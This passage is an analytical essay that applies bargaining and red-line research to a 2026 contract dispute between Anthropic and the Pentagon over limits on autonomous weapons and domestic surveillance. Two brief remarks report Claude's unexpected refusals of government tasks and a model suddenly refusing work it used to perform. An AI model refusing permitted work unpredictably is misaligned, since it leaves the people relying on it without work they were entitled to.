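An experiment that looked more like bargaining gave better results. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), two players saw a grid with a base for each of them and some discs worth money. Each player secretly claimed discs. If their claims didn't overlap, both kept what they had claimed; otherwise both got nothing. In some two-disc games, each disc lay near one player's base, while in others the positions favoured neither player. The table gives the share of the available money that players could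 expect to earn.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | Neutral positions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The rule "take the nearer disc" helped a lot when the discs were worth 6 and 5, but hardly at all when they were worth 10 and 1. In the second case, nearly half the players whose nearer disc was the poor one didn't settle for it.

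Communication reduces the effect further. In a 2014 experiment that Isoni and colleagues also review, players had 90 seconds to make and change their claims in full view of each other. They first made sure no money was left over, then made the shares as equal as they could. Nearness mattered only when there was more than one way to do both, and then it influenced who got the bigger share.

This suggests that a developer can't rely on a clear limit to stop a state from doing something it badly wants to do. A clear limit helps most when the state loses little by respecting it, which is a good argument for limits on things the state doesn't much need but a weaker one for limits on things it already plans to do.

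### How states get around red lines

Governments have a great deal of experience with each other's red lines. In *Advancing Without Attacking*, the political scientist Dan Altman argued that a state in a crisis often looks for a gap in its opponent's red line and takes as much as it can without crossing the line, rather than testing whether the opponent is willing to fight.

In 1948, for example, the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into West Berlin but didn't attack the Western soldiers there. The Western powers then flew supplies in, and the Soviets could have stopped them only by shooting down aircraft. Each side had found a move that left the other to decide whether to start a war.

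Altman listed four weaknesses that make a line easy to get around:

- An arbitrary line has nothing to distinguish it from the positions on either side of it, like the limit of 1,000 people.
- An imprecise line leaves room for honest disagreement about whether an act crosses it.
- An incomplete line has a way around it, as when a rule protects a garrison but not its supplies.
- An unverifiable line is one that its owner can't tell has been crossed.

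Avoiding all four together is hard. *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller, 2017) compares lines that a government might draw against another country's nuclear programme, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Other countries can usually detect a test, but by then the bomb exists. Enrichment comes earlier, but it is a matter of degree, since power stations also use enriched uranium. Building a weapon is what people actually fear, but a country can do it in secret.

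An AI developer can refuse to sign a contract that permits a use, or it can forbid the use itself. Refusing the contract is easier to check, but people care about the use. The developer would do well to insist on both, and on some way of monitoring the use.

Better wording has its limits, however. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) argued that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused "unduly" on where to set a red line, and that Cold War arms control debates paid too little attention to what the Soviets wanted. A government that badly wants to track its citizens will look for a way around any agreed wording, while rough wording may be enough for a government with no such plans.

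### Three wordings

The limit "no fully autonomous weapons" is a problem because the word "fully" leaves unclear how much human control is required. A person might approve each target before a strike, or approve a list of fifty targets at once. The weapon might attack unless somebody objects within twenty seconds, or a person might choose only the area and the hour. A state could move from the first arrangement to the last in small steps and claim at each step that a human was still involved.

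The phrase also doesn't clearly rule out using the model to rank targets for an officer who approves them at a glance, or to write software that a weapon then runs without the model.

A tighter version would bar the model from any system that strikes a target no person has individually approved. Whether someone approved a target is a yes-or-no question, and the approval can leave a record for an inspector to read. But this version would also rule out defences against incoming missiles, which may have to fire before anyone can approve a target, so a state will give up more to avoid it than to avoid the vaguer limit. An officer can also approve every target without looking, which complies with the rule but gains the developer very little.

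The limit "no mass domestic surveillance" is ambiguous in three places. "Mass" is a matter of degree, so a government could expand surveillance in small steps, none of which clearly crosses the line. "Domestic" might or might not cover an American abroad, a foreigner in the United States, or a phone call between the two. "Surveillance" suggests collecting information, so an agency could argue that the limit doesn't apply to analysing records that it bought from a data broker or that another agency already held. This last gap is the biggest for language models, because they are good at reading and connecting existing records.

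The developer could define the limit by the kind of analysis rather than the number of people, for instance by forbidding the model to analyse personal data about anyone in the United States unless a court order names that person. Whether an order exists is a yes-or-no question, but this limit is much broader and would block security clearances and payroll checks unless the contract made exceptions for them. Each exception would then need its own definition. The developer therefore has to choose between a short phrase that the state can interpret loosely and a precise rule that the state has more reason to reject.

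"Appropriate human judgment" is the weakest of the three. US military policy on autonomous weapons has used nearly the same words since 2012, so an official can sign them without changing anything. In a military operation, a commander will decide how much judgment is appropriate, and could decide that a fast enough battle allows for very little. A developer might reasonably accept the phrase as a courtesy to the official alongside a firmer rule, but shouldn't count it as a red line.

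### The pull of "all lawful uses"

Schelling's argument for simple limits creates a problem for the narrow red lines strategy. Zero is the most conspicuous number of restrictions a company could place on an army, and it is the state's position. "No company limits" is as simple a rule as Schelling's "no gas". A developer that asks for two limits is proposing "some", and has to explain why it should be two and not three.

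The phrase "all lawful uses" also makes the law the limit, a boundary that neither side drew for this dispute. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, tested whether a legal rule can move negotiators towards it even when nobody enforces it. They asked 92 law students to imagine a contract that was settled except for what a party would owe for breaking it. The student and the other party preferred different remedies. Each would put a final proposal in an envelope, and there would be no contract unless the two matched.

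With no legal rule in the background, 72% of students insisted on their own remedy. Other students learned that the law supplied the other party's remedy whenever a contract didn't mention one. Only 42% of them insisted on their own, even though the parties were free to choose differently. The rule had given them a reason to expect the other side to hold firm.

That happened when both parties would rather accept the other's remedy than lose the contract. When both preferred no contract, 90% insisted without the rule and 78% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the result carries over to AI developers, one that would rather leave than sign has little reason to be drawn to "all lawful uses". But a large enough penalty for refusing would put the developer in the same position as the students who gave way.

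Proposing a term first also helps. In one of Schelling's games, pairs of players had to choose the same letter from a list of five, and one player in each pair proposed R just before the organiser cut off communication. Most players in both roles chose R, even though those who received the proposal had no chance to agree to it. Hegseth's memorandum likewise made the department's phrase the proposal that every developer had to answer.

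A developer can make the phrase "all lawful uses" less appealing by asking what it means in practice. The law on AI surveillance and weapons is unsettled, Congress and the courts can change it, and the government's own lawyers usually interpret it first, sometimes in secret. The phrase makes clear who decides, but not what will happen. The developer can also give each of its limits a separate reason that doesn't extend to other uses. "We have values" could justify any number of limits, but with a reason such as "Our model makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone," the developer can show the official why there isn't a third limit.

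### Does naming two limits permit everything else?

Some critics of short lists worry that a developer that names two forbidden uses has, in effect, agreed to all the others. For example, if the contract forbids autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, an agency that wants the model to write propaganda for a foreign election can point out that the developer didn't object to that. Lawyers often read contracts this way, treating a list of exceptions as complete.

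A short list of limits does permit everything that isn't on it, and the strategy depends on that permission. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" works only if it comes with a promise not to shoot someone who stops. Likewise, the state has reason to accept two limits only if it believes the developer won't add a third next month. In return for its two limits, the developer gives up the right to object to anything else.

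The usual argument for having few limits is that nobody would believe a longer list. The direct evidence for this is thin, since none of these experiments compared two limits with fifteen. Schelling found something similar when he asked people to divide a tax bill without talking to each other. Given only the two incomes, most divided it in proportion to income. When he added family size, spending habits and other details, most split it evenly. A long list of restrictions may likewise make it harder to notice the two that matter.

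One reason to set few limits is that a developer probably wouldn't give up a large contract, or accept a punishment, over its twelfth most important restriction, and backing down on that one would make the state doubt its commitment to the other eleven. The list should therefore contain only the uses that the developer would accept such a penalty rather than allow, which for most companies will be very few.

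Schelling mentioned another way to protect what a list leaves out. Someone who can't define a commitment in detail may gain from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, because an opponent who can't predict the reaction will stay further from the line. This is bad advice for a supplier, because an army needs to know beforehand whether its software will work. Claude's unexpected refusals of some government tasks later helped the government in court.

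The hardest cases are uses that nobody has thought of yet, and AI will have many of them. If the developer adds a limit in the middle of a contract, it looks as if it never meant the list to be final. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* made a similar complaint about governments that lost credibility because their red lines kept moving. The developer can avoid some of this damage by signing for one year instead of five and saying at the start that it will review its list at each renewal. The state then knows when a new limit might come and has time to find another supplier. The developer, in turn, has to wait no more than a year to correct an omission.

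## Why would a state refuse a limit that costs it little?

The Pentagon refused Anthropic's two limits even though it seemed to have no plans to do what they prohibited. In February 2026 its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He also wrote that "we will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, as O'Brien reported in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said that neither limit affected any current operation, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

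Sarah Shoker, who had led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, pointed out in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that on weapons Anthropic was asking for roughly what US policy already required, "appropriate levels of human judgement". She suggested three explanations. The two sides may have been talking past each other, they may have disagreed about what human judgment means in practice, or the department may have taken the refusal as an affront to its authority and feared that accepting the limits would cause it bigger problems in a later disagreement. She added that this administration cared a great deal about projecting strength.

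The surveillance limit probably mattered more to the state than Parnell's statement suggests. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times and the Atlantic, says that the department wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories. Anthropic asked for a binding guarantee against this, and the department refused. An agency can often buy such data legally, so an official could sincerely deny any interest in illegal surveillance and still want to use Claude this way.

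A state may also want to keep an option it doesn't expect to need. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a future war will make a forbidden use worth 200 units to the state. Giving up that use today is an expected loss of 10 units. The department can revise its own weapons policy when it likes, but would need the supplier's agreement to revise a contract.

Under both explanations, the limits are more burdensome than they looked. But a state might refuse even a limit that is no burden in itself, if accepting it would encourage other suppliers to ask for limits of their own. This is a precedent cost, meaning what a party loses in later dealings with others because they saw it concede.

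### The chain store

Economists study precedent costs with a game that Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and the chain then either shares the market or starts a price war. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, gave the payoffs in a general form, which the following numbers fit:

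| What happens in a town | Rival gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival opens, chain shares the market | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival opens, chain starts a price war | −0.5 | −1 |

A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market, so it would share if there were only one town. Selten showed that it would also share in all twenty towns if everyone is rational and knows the payoffs, even though fighting the first rival seems like a way to scare off the other nineteen. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain will share. A fight in the nineteenth town can't change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain will share there too, and the rival, knowing this, opens his store. The same reasoning works all the way back to the first town.

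Selten called this a paradox, because hardly anyone would expect a real chain to behave that way. Kreps and Wilson resolved it by making the rivals slightly unsure whether the chain enjoys price wars. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it does. Even a chain that doesn't enjoy them now has a reason to fight early, because sharing even once would reveal this, and every later rival would then open. The rivals understand this, so with the payoffs above, the first seventeen of the twenty stay out. Only the last three towns are at any risk, because by then the chain has too little left to protect.

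A state that buys from several AI developers is in a position like the chain's. Accepting one developer's limit is like sharing the market with a new rival, and refusing it is like starting a price war. Refusing hurts the state now but may discourage the next developer from asking for a limit. Kreps and Wilson noted that their analysis is the same if a single rival gets repeated chances to enter, so a state with only one supplier could still worry that the supplier will ask for a third limit next year.

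Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that he wanted several AI suppliers and would give them "all the same exact terms" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Under that policy, any concession the department made to one supplier would extend to the others.

The developer has a reputation to protect too, since other governments can see whether it gives in. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the chain faces a single rival repeatedly, and each is unsure about the other. Both may fight even though each is almost certain at the start to lose money in the short run, much as in the war of attrition described earlier.

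### Ten demands with a precedent cost

In the earlier ten-demand example, the state gets 80 from a deal with the developer's two limits and 70 from another supplier, so it accepts. Now suppose that three other suppliers are watching. If the state accepts the limits, each of the three has a 50% chance of asking for limits of its own, and the state would lose 10 for each one that does. The expected loss from setting the precedent is 15, which reduces the value of the deal to 65. The state refuses because that is less than the 70 it can get elsewhere.

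| What the limits rule out | No precedent cost | Precedent cost of 15 | Precedent cost of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the state wants | 100 | 85 | 65 |
| One thing it wants | 90 | 75 | 55 |
| Two things it wants | 80 | 65 | 45 |

Narrower limits reduce what the state loses under this contract, but not what it loses by setting a precedent of accepting a supplier's limit, however narrow. If the loss from that precedent is 35, the state would rather use the other supplier than accept even a limit on a use it doesn't want. A developer that has already cut its list to two limits and is still refused can't assume that cutting it to one will help.

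With a precedent cost of 15, the state would accept one limit, since it gets 75 from accepting and 70 from refusing. But the developer gets −26 from a deal with one limit, so it would rather leave if there is no penalty. No contract at the original price is acceptable to both sides, although one was before the precedent cost was added.

The other suppliers can change this result by holding the same limits. The alternative supplier is then worth 50 to the state instead of 70, so the state does better by accepting a deal worth 65. A developer that holds a limit alone bears all the consequences of the state's worry about the others. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter supporting Amodei's position. O'Brien reported that they wrote that the department was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in".

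### Do governments act on this worry?

The best-known evidence comes from civil conflicts. Barbara Walter's *Building Reputation* (2006) studied how governments responded to separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. It found that governments with many ethnic groups, any of which might later demand self-rule, conceded less to the group already demanding it, as we would expect if governments worry about precedents. Governments that had refused one group were also significantly less likely to face a second or third challenge. Walter's later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that trying to secede would bring heavy losses.

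*SDM* (Sambanis, Germann and Schädel, 2018) reproduced Walter's main result, which is based on 86 movements in 51 countries. Walter had used a four-step scale, from nothing to independence, to score the most that each government ever conceded. In her statistical model, each additional ethnic group in a country lowered a movement's underlying score by 0.10 (standard error 0.05). A movement with an even chance of winning at least something would have a 46% chance if its country had one more group, and about a 16% chance if it had ten more. This would be a large effect in a country as diverse as India.

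The result did not hold up when Sambanis and colleagues checked the data. They compared Walter's scores with their own for the 51 movements in both datasets. Walter had recorded no concession in 59% of them, whereas they found at least some concession in 96%. Walter gave the Nagas and Tripuris in India a score of zero, for example, although India had given each of them a state. When the researchers put their own scores into Walter's model, the effect of an additional group shrank from −0.10 to −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a new sample of 101 movements, the effect was slightly positive.

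Sambanis and colleagues suspected that a concession encourages other challengers, but only those who resemble the one who won it. Independence for Puerto Rico, they suggested, wouldn't necessarily set a precedent for Texas, because Puerto Rico has a different legal status. In the ten-demand example, the precedent harmed the state equally whatever the limits said. If they are right, a developer can reduce that harm by tying its limit to something peculiar to its own product. Other suppliers would have less to copy from "Our model can't yet tell a soldier from a farmer" than from "We decide what our software is for."

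The precedent a concession sets may also depend on how it was won. In *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, Bormann and Savun studied ethnic groups in 120 countries between 1946 and 2013. Giving one group autonomy was associated with new rebellions by others only when the government had conceded after fighting, and only among groups that had neither autonomy nor a share of power. Contract disputes differ greatly from civil wars, but the same logic would make a limit in an ordinary contract a weaker precedent than one a state accepts after a public ultimatum. The department had already accepted Anthropic's usage policy in 2025 without a public fight, but by the following February any concession would have looked like a defeat.

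Laboratory evidence suggests that people care about precedents even when they have little reason to. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had subjects at Princeton play a version of the chain-store game against either four or eight challengers. For a third of the defenders, fighting was the better choice in any single round, but the challengers didn't know which defenders these were. Fighting worked, since challengers who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge. But defenders with four challengers fought early on about as often as those with eight, although in theory they should have fought much less.

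The department had AI contracts with four companies at the time of the dispute, so in theory it had only a modest reason to make an example of one. If officials behave like these subjects, they may fight as though the department had contracts with many more. But the subjects were playing for small sums, and a procurement official has lawyers and time to think.

### Can two sides share authority?

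Disputes over money are usually easier to settle than disputes over who is in charge. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both the losses of war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 10. The first state can expect 50 from fighting and the second 30. Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war.

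Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might still fail to reach such a deal. They may have private information and a motive to lie about it, as with the bluffs discussed earlier. The issue may be indivisible, so the two sides can't split it, as when two princes claim the same throne. Or there may be a commitment problem, where both sides would like a deal but one can't trust the other to keep it.

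Fearon doubted that indivisibility explains many wars, because the side that gets the throne can compensate the other with money or land. Compensation also works in the ten-demand example. With a precedent cost of 15, the state gets 65 from a deal with two limits and needs 70, while the developer gets 34 and needs 0. If the developer cuts its price by 10, the state gets 75 and the developer still gets 24. But in practice an official may find it hard to tell Congress that he gave a company a say over weapons in return for a discount.

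A contract could also divide authority over use directly. It could let the Secretary override a limit in an emergency, with written notice to Congress. Or it could let the state use the model as it likes, but let the developer withdraw the model after six months' notice if the state crosses a named line. Under this second arrangement, the state would always decide what the military does, and the developer would decide only whether to keep supplying the model. Neither arrangement fully protects the developer, because the government would decide what counts as an emergency and could carry out a great deal of surveillance during the six months' notice.

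Neither arrangement can divide final authority over a particular use, because the state either can overrule the supplier or can't. Fearon thought that issues usually become indivisible because of domestic politics, and something similar may have happened here. A clause about autonomous weapons can be worded in many ways, but after Parnell publicly promised that no company would dictate terms, any wording that came from a company was harder to accept.

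The commitment problem is probably the more serious obstacle. Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* points out that an AI company can tighten its usage rules quickly, while a government needs much longer to amend its contracts and retrain its staff. A model may suddenly refuse a task it used to perform, and the more the state has built on that model, the more such a change would hurt.

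Suppose switching suppliers is easy today, so the state's alternative is worth 70, but after two years of building on the developer's model that alternative will be worth only 40. The developer could then add three more limits. This would reduce the deal's value to the state from 80 to 50, and the state would have to accept. The developer would gain only 6 from the extra limits, but the state can't be sure the developer won't add them. The state may therefore prefer to break with the developer now, while switching is still easy.

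Fearon used similar reasoning to explain why a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger. Ahsan Butt's *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?* (2017) applied it to separatists, arguing that governments fight because a new country would shift the balance of power quickly. Walter had argued instead that they fight to deter other groups.

Officials did worry about dependence. When the dispute began, Claude was the only AI model the military could use in classified settings, and one official admitted to Axios that it would be hard to replace quickly. Michael described a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised how much they relied on one supplier.

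A developer can reduce this fear by promising not to add limits during a contract and not to change a model the military already uses unless the military consents. It can also promise to keep supplying the model for as long as switching would take. The one-year contracts suggested earlier would make the problem worse if the state needed two years to switch.

The developer also faces a commitment problem, because officials who have no interest in a use today can change their minds or be replaced by people who never promised to avoid it. So a developer wants the limit in the contract even when it believes the officials. Anthropic also complained that the department's last offer included legal language that would let officials disregard the safeguards at will.

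### Who should decide?

Some officials would object to a supplier's limits even if they set no precedent. Pentagon officials think elected leaders and military commanders, not private technology firms, should make operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications*. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a programme's budget or change the law, but neither can vote out the head of an AI company. If AI becomes as important to armies as some developers predict, a few companies could gain a veto over what a country does in a war.

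This argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's limits are good ones. If suppliers may set limits on military use, an owner who opposes an alliance may refuse to let his software help defend the ally. Shoker was sympathetic to Anthropic's demands but wrote that "democracy can't survive on the goodwill of CEOs".

A limit can also endanger people in a crisis that its drafters did not foresee. Michael feared that a guardrail might trigger a refusal in "the next fight" and leave American troops at risk. He became worried after hearing that Anthropic had asked Palantir, a defence contractor, whether the military had used Claude in a raid on Venezuela. Anthropic called the question routine. But a commander under attack can't renegotiate a contract, and if four suppliers had different limits, he would need to know what each one's software would refuse.

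One reply is that a company that declines to supply something isn't governing anyone, since sellers ordinarily set terms and a buyer who dislikes them can buy elsewhere. The department signed an original contract that required it to follow Anthropic's usage policy like everyone else, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. Peter Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, added that the company had stated its two limits up front and had never objected to a particular military operation. A commander who knows the limits beforehand can use other software for tasks they rule out.

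This reply is stronger when the state has more suppliers. When Claude was the only model cleared for classified work, a limit on Claude in practice limited what the military could do with advanced AI in that work. After the department brought in OpenAI and xAI, the same limit restricted only one product. That made the democratic objection to the limit much weaker, but it also meant the limit did less to prevent the use it prohibited.

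Another reply is that the law hasn't caught up with the technology. Congress's limits on surveillance mattered less when nobody had time to read millions of people's records, and a language model removes that obstacle without a vote in Congress. Shoker noted that governments also stretch the law, citing the Bush administration's legal memos on torture and the Obama administration's way of counting civilian deaths from drone strikes. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that the main danger is flexible policies that gradually weaken human judgment without crossing an obvious legal line.

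A defender of the state can answer that Congress should then update the law, and that a company has no special right to fill the gap. This is a good answer in the long run, but Congress can take years, and the developer has to decide now whether to supply the model. If the developer declines in the meantime, Congress can still permit or forbid the use.

The democratic argument therefore seems strongest against a sole supplier that can change its rules, and weakest against one of several suppliers with a short, fixed list of limits. A government that believes elected officials should decide has a good reason to buy elsewhere or pass a law, but it would need a further reason to damage the company's business with private customers.

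### Many agencies

Treating the state as a single bargainer hides disagreements within it. The Decoder reported that the CIA, which used Claude, and other intelligence agencies privately pressed for a settlement. Members of Congress from both parties raised concerns about the department's approach. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's best-known AI project, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said that large language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons.

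Agencies differ partly because a deal has different downsides for each of them. In the ten-demand example, an agency that only uses the model compares 80 with 70 and wants the deal. The officials who negotiate with every supplier also subtract 15 for the precedent, so they compare 65 with 70 and refuse. A developer that talks mostly to users can easily misjudge its position, because people who don't write the contract may truthfully say that the limits cause them no trouble.

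## What do negotiation studies show about yielding on most issues and holding a few?

A developer that uses the narrow red lines strategy gives up a lot before it refuses anything, hoping that the concessions will make officials more willing to accept the refusals. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea, mostly by having students bargain over invented jobs, land and factories.

### Trading one issue for another

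Suppose a couple disagree about a holiday. She wants the coast and a cheap campsite, and he wants the mountains and a good hotel. If she cares mostly about the coast and he cares mostly about the hotel, a good hotel on the coast suits both better than a modest guesthouse halfway between.

This kind of trade is called logrolling. The psychologist Dean Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, described it as each side conceding on the issues it cares less about in exchange for those it cares about more. In an invented example, a state and a developer disagree about whether a model may help with cyberattacks and whether it may analyse bulk data on citizens. Winning the first issue is worth 50 to the state and 10 to the developer. Winning the second is worth 20 to the state and 40 to the developer.

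| Outcome | State gets | Developer gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues evenly | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| State wins cyberattacks, developer wins data | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| State wins both | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Developer wins both | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The trade leaves each side 15 better off than splitting both issues. But the state would rather win both, so it will trade only if the developer can still withhold something. A developer that has already allowed cyberattacks as a gesture of goodwill has given away what it could have traded. The state keeps its 50 and starts bargaining for the other 20. Anthropic was in roughly this position by January 2026, when its policy for the department already permitted offensive cyber operations.

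Logrolling also fails when both sides care most about the same issue. If the data were worth 60 to the state instead of 20, the combined value would be highest with the state winning both issues, and the state would have to compensate the developer. Pruitt called this "nonspecific compensation", where one side gets what it wants and repays the other with something unrelated. A developer with a real red line won't accept such a trade, so any compensation would have to come from the developer, for example through a lower price.

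To find a trade, each side has to learn what the other values, and a developer may not want to tell a hostile official which concession would hurt it most. In *Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation: The disruptive effects of punitive capability* (1998), De Dreu, Giebels and Van de Vliert tested their prediction that cooperative negotiators with more power to punish would trust each other less and reveal less about their priorities. If threats work this way in government contracting, a state that threatens a supplier makes a trade harder to find.

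Negotiators who distrust each other can still find trades by exchanging package offers. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) combined earlier experiments and found that pairs who often made offers covering several issues at once reached better joint results, even after controlling for how much information they shared. In a second study, with senior managers, those with low trust used such offers more than those with high trust. The managers who gained most from them also considered the offers as a whole instead of issue by issue. A plausible reason is that a negotiator can learn the other side's priorities from which packages it rejects, without trusting what it says.

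A developer can put its concessions and red lines in one proposal, such as "We will permit these eight uses if the contract rules out these two." If it concedes the eight first and then asks to rule out the two, the state can accept the concessions and refuse the request.

### Firm about ends, flexible about means

Much of the standard advice to negotiators seems to recommend narrow red lines. In *Flexibility in Conflict Episodes*, Pruitt (1995) argued that six of the most common tactics in conflicts are forms of "firm flexibility". These include conceding only up to a point, and holding a position while looking for a way to compensate the other side. A teaching manual from McGraw-Hill Education likewise advises students to be "firm but flexible", with the firmness reserved for their primary interests.

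A red line is different from an interest, however. Pruitt's advice is usually summed up as being firm about ends and flexible about means. A developer's end might be to keep an unreliable model from killing the wrong person. A contract clause banning autonomous weapons is one means to that end. Others include a reliability test the model must pass first, a rule that an officer approves each target, or a right to inspect the records afterwards. A developer that insists on its clause and rejects these alternatives is being firm about means.

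A developer that is flexible about how its goal is met is also more exposed to salami tactics, since each substitute may be slightly weaker than the last. It can reduce this risk by deciding before the talks which two or three arrangements would achieve the goal, and treating any other offer as a refusal.

*Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000), a meta-analysis that pooled 28 earlier studies, provides the best statistical support for combining firmness with cooperation. It compared negotiators who cared about both sides' results with those who cared only about their own. The first group argued less, solved more problems and reached higher joint outcomes, but only when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown.

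The table above suggests why. Two friendly negotiators who yield easily may split both issues and get 35 and 25, because neither cares enough to look for a better deal. If each refuses to accept less than 40, they have to keep looking until they find the trade that gives them 50 and 40. Hüffmeier and Hertel's (2012) German review of the field, *Erfolgreich verhandeln* ("Negotiating Successfully"), similarly concluded that some initial resistance to concessions may be necessary for high joint gains.

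This is encouraging for a developer that is both friendly and stubborn, but it only partly supports narrow red lines. The meta-analysis measured the two sides' combined gains, so a state could still take most of them. It also compared negotiators by how stubborn they were overall, and one who yields easily on eight issues and never on two doesn't clearly belong in the more stubborn or the less stubborn group.

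A developer can't choose the state's motives, but that may matter less than it seems. *Social Motives in Negotiation* studied pairs in a simulated job negotiation, including some in which one person was cooperative and the other selfish. All types of pair reached high joint gains in the same general way, by talking more about priorities and arguing less.

### Toughness, money and goodwill

When negotiators have only one issue to settle, such as a price, they have nothing to trade. Those who make high demands and few, small concessions then tend to get more than those who concede readily in the hope that the other side will too. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled 34 studies of such negotiations, with over 7,000 participants according to *Negotiation strategies*, a press release from Leuphana University.

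Hard strategies earned more across 135 measurements of economic results, while soft strategies did better across 30 measurements of how people felt about the negotiation and each other. The press release warned that toughness can strain later cooperation and advised politicians forming a coalition to compromise.

Hard bargainers did best when they could see their opponent, when the opponent was a man, when they were told to maximise their own result, and when they knew what range of deals the other side could accept. Soft bargainers did best when they closely matched the other side's concessions in timing and size.

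The researchers expected a soft approach to get better deals than a tough one when a breakdown was likely and would hurt a lot, but it didn't. These experiments therefore give a developer that faces a heavy penalty for refusing no reason to expect a better deal from being accommodating. The same findings would encourage a state to be tough with the developer.

Making a tough opening demand looks less attractive when failed negotiations are included. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025), Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues pooled 90 studies with 16,334 participants to compare the effects of ambitious and moderate opening demands. They pointed out that earlier research had often left out talks that ended without a deal, which can exaggerate the benefits of ambition.

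| Effect of an ambitious first offer | Average size | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal for the person who made it, if there was one | +1.14 | 187 |
| Chance of reaching a deal | −0.42 | 13 |
| How the other side felt afterwards | −0.40 | 41 |

The effect sizes are in standard deviations, and 1.14 is very large. If results follow a bell curve, about 87% of ambitious openers did better than the average moderate one. The other two effects are smaller, but a lost deal can cancel out the gains from many slightly better ones. In two new experiments with 2,121 people, Petrowsky and colleagues found the same pattern, and anger explained much of the damage to deals and goodwill.

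All these effects shrank as the number of issues grew, so they are probably weaker in a complicated government contract. Aiming high seems to help more generally. A separate meta-analysis, *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner, 2020), found that negotiators with more difficult goals got better results for themselves whether or not there was anything to trade. Making the goal more specific had no detectable effect.

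These results count against opening with the two limits alone, which leaves the developer with no concessions to offer. A developer that starts by asking for six restrictions, and openly describes four of them as preferences, can concede those four.

Tone may matter too. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) described a field experiment in which researchers posed as iPhone buyers on Craigslist. Firm messages won larger discounts than warm ones. In a laboratory negotiation over an antique sugar bowl, being warm and friendly made buyers pay about 15% more. But someone selling a phone to a stranger expects never to deal with the buyer again, whereas a developer may need the same officials' cooperation for years.

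### Does one concession bring another?

People generally expect a concession in return for their own, and often walk away if they don't get one. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier tested this in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (2023) with 173 people in Germany, most of them university students. Each played a company buying a factory and negotiated by online chat with a seller who was really the experimenter following a script.

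The buyer could build a new factory for €30 million, and the seller had another offer of €12 million, so any price in between was better for both than no deal. The buyer opened at €11 million and the seller at €31 million, and they had six rounds to negotiate. Whenever the buyer raised his offer, the seller announced how much the buyer had conceded and how much the seller would concede in return. Sometimes the seller matched the buyer's concession, and sometimes he conceded only a quarter as much. After the sixth round, the buyer could accept or reject the seller's last offer.

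| What the seller gave back | Talks that failed |
|---|---|
| The full amount in every round | 14% |
| The full amount for three rounds, then a quarter | 30% |
| A quarter for three rounds, then the full amount | 33% |
| A quarter in every round | 68% |

For example, a buyer who raised his offer by €12 million, from 11 to 23, would get a consistently stingy seller to lower the price by only €3 million, from 31 to 28. Accepting 28 would still save the buyer €2 million compared with building his own factory, but many buyers in that position refused. They were angrier than the other buyers and more likely to think that the seller had never wanted a deal.

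The two middle rows are nearly the same, so how much the seller conceded overall mattered more than when. This is encouraging for a developer that concedes a lot early and then stops. But buyers grew angrier as the talks went on if the seller was generous first and stingy later, while buyers who faced the reverse order came to think better of the seller's intentions. By the end, the difference in anger between these two groups wasn't statistically significant.

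If officials add up concessions as these buyers did, a developer that has accepted eight of ten demands should rarely lose the deal over the last two. But an official may not count the eight as concessions. If he believes the military was always entitled to every lawful use, he will think the developer has conceded nothing, because it should never have withheld those uses in the first place. The seller in the experiment stated the size of each concession, and a developer should do the same, in writing.

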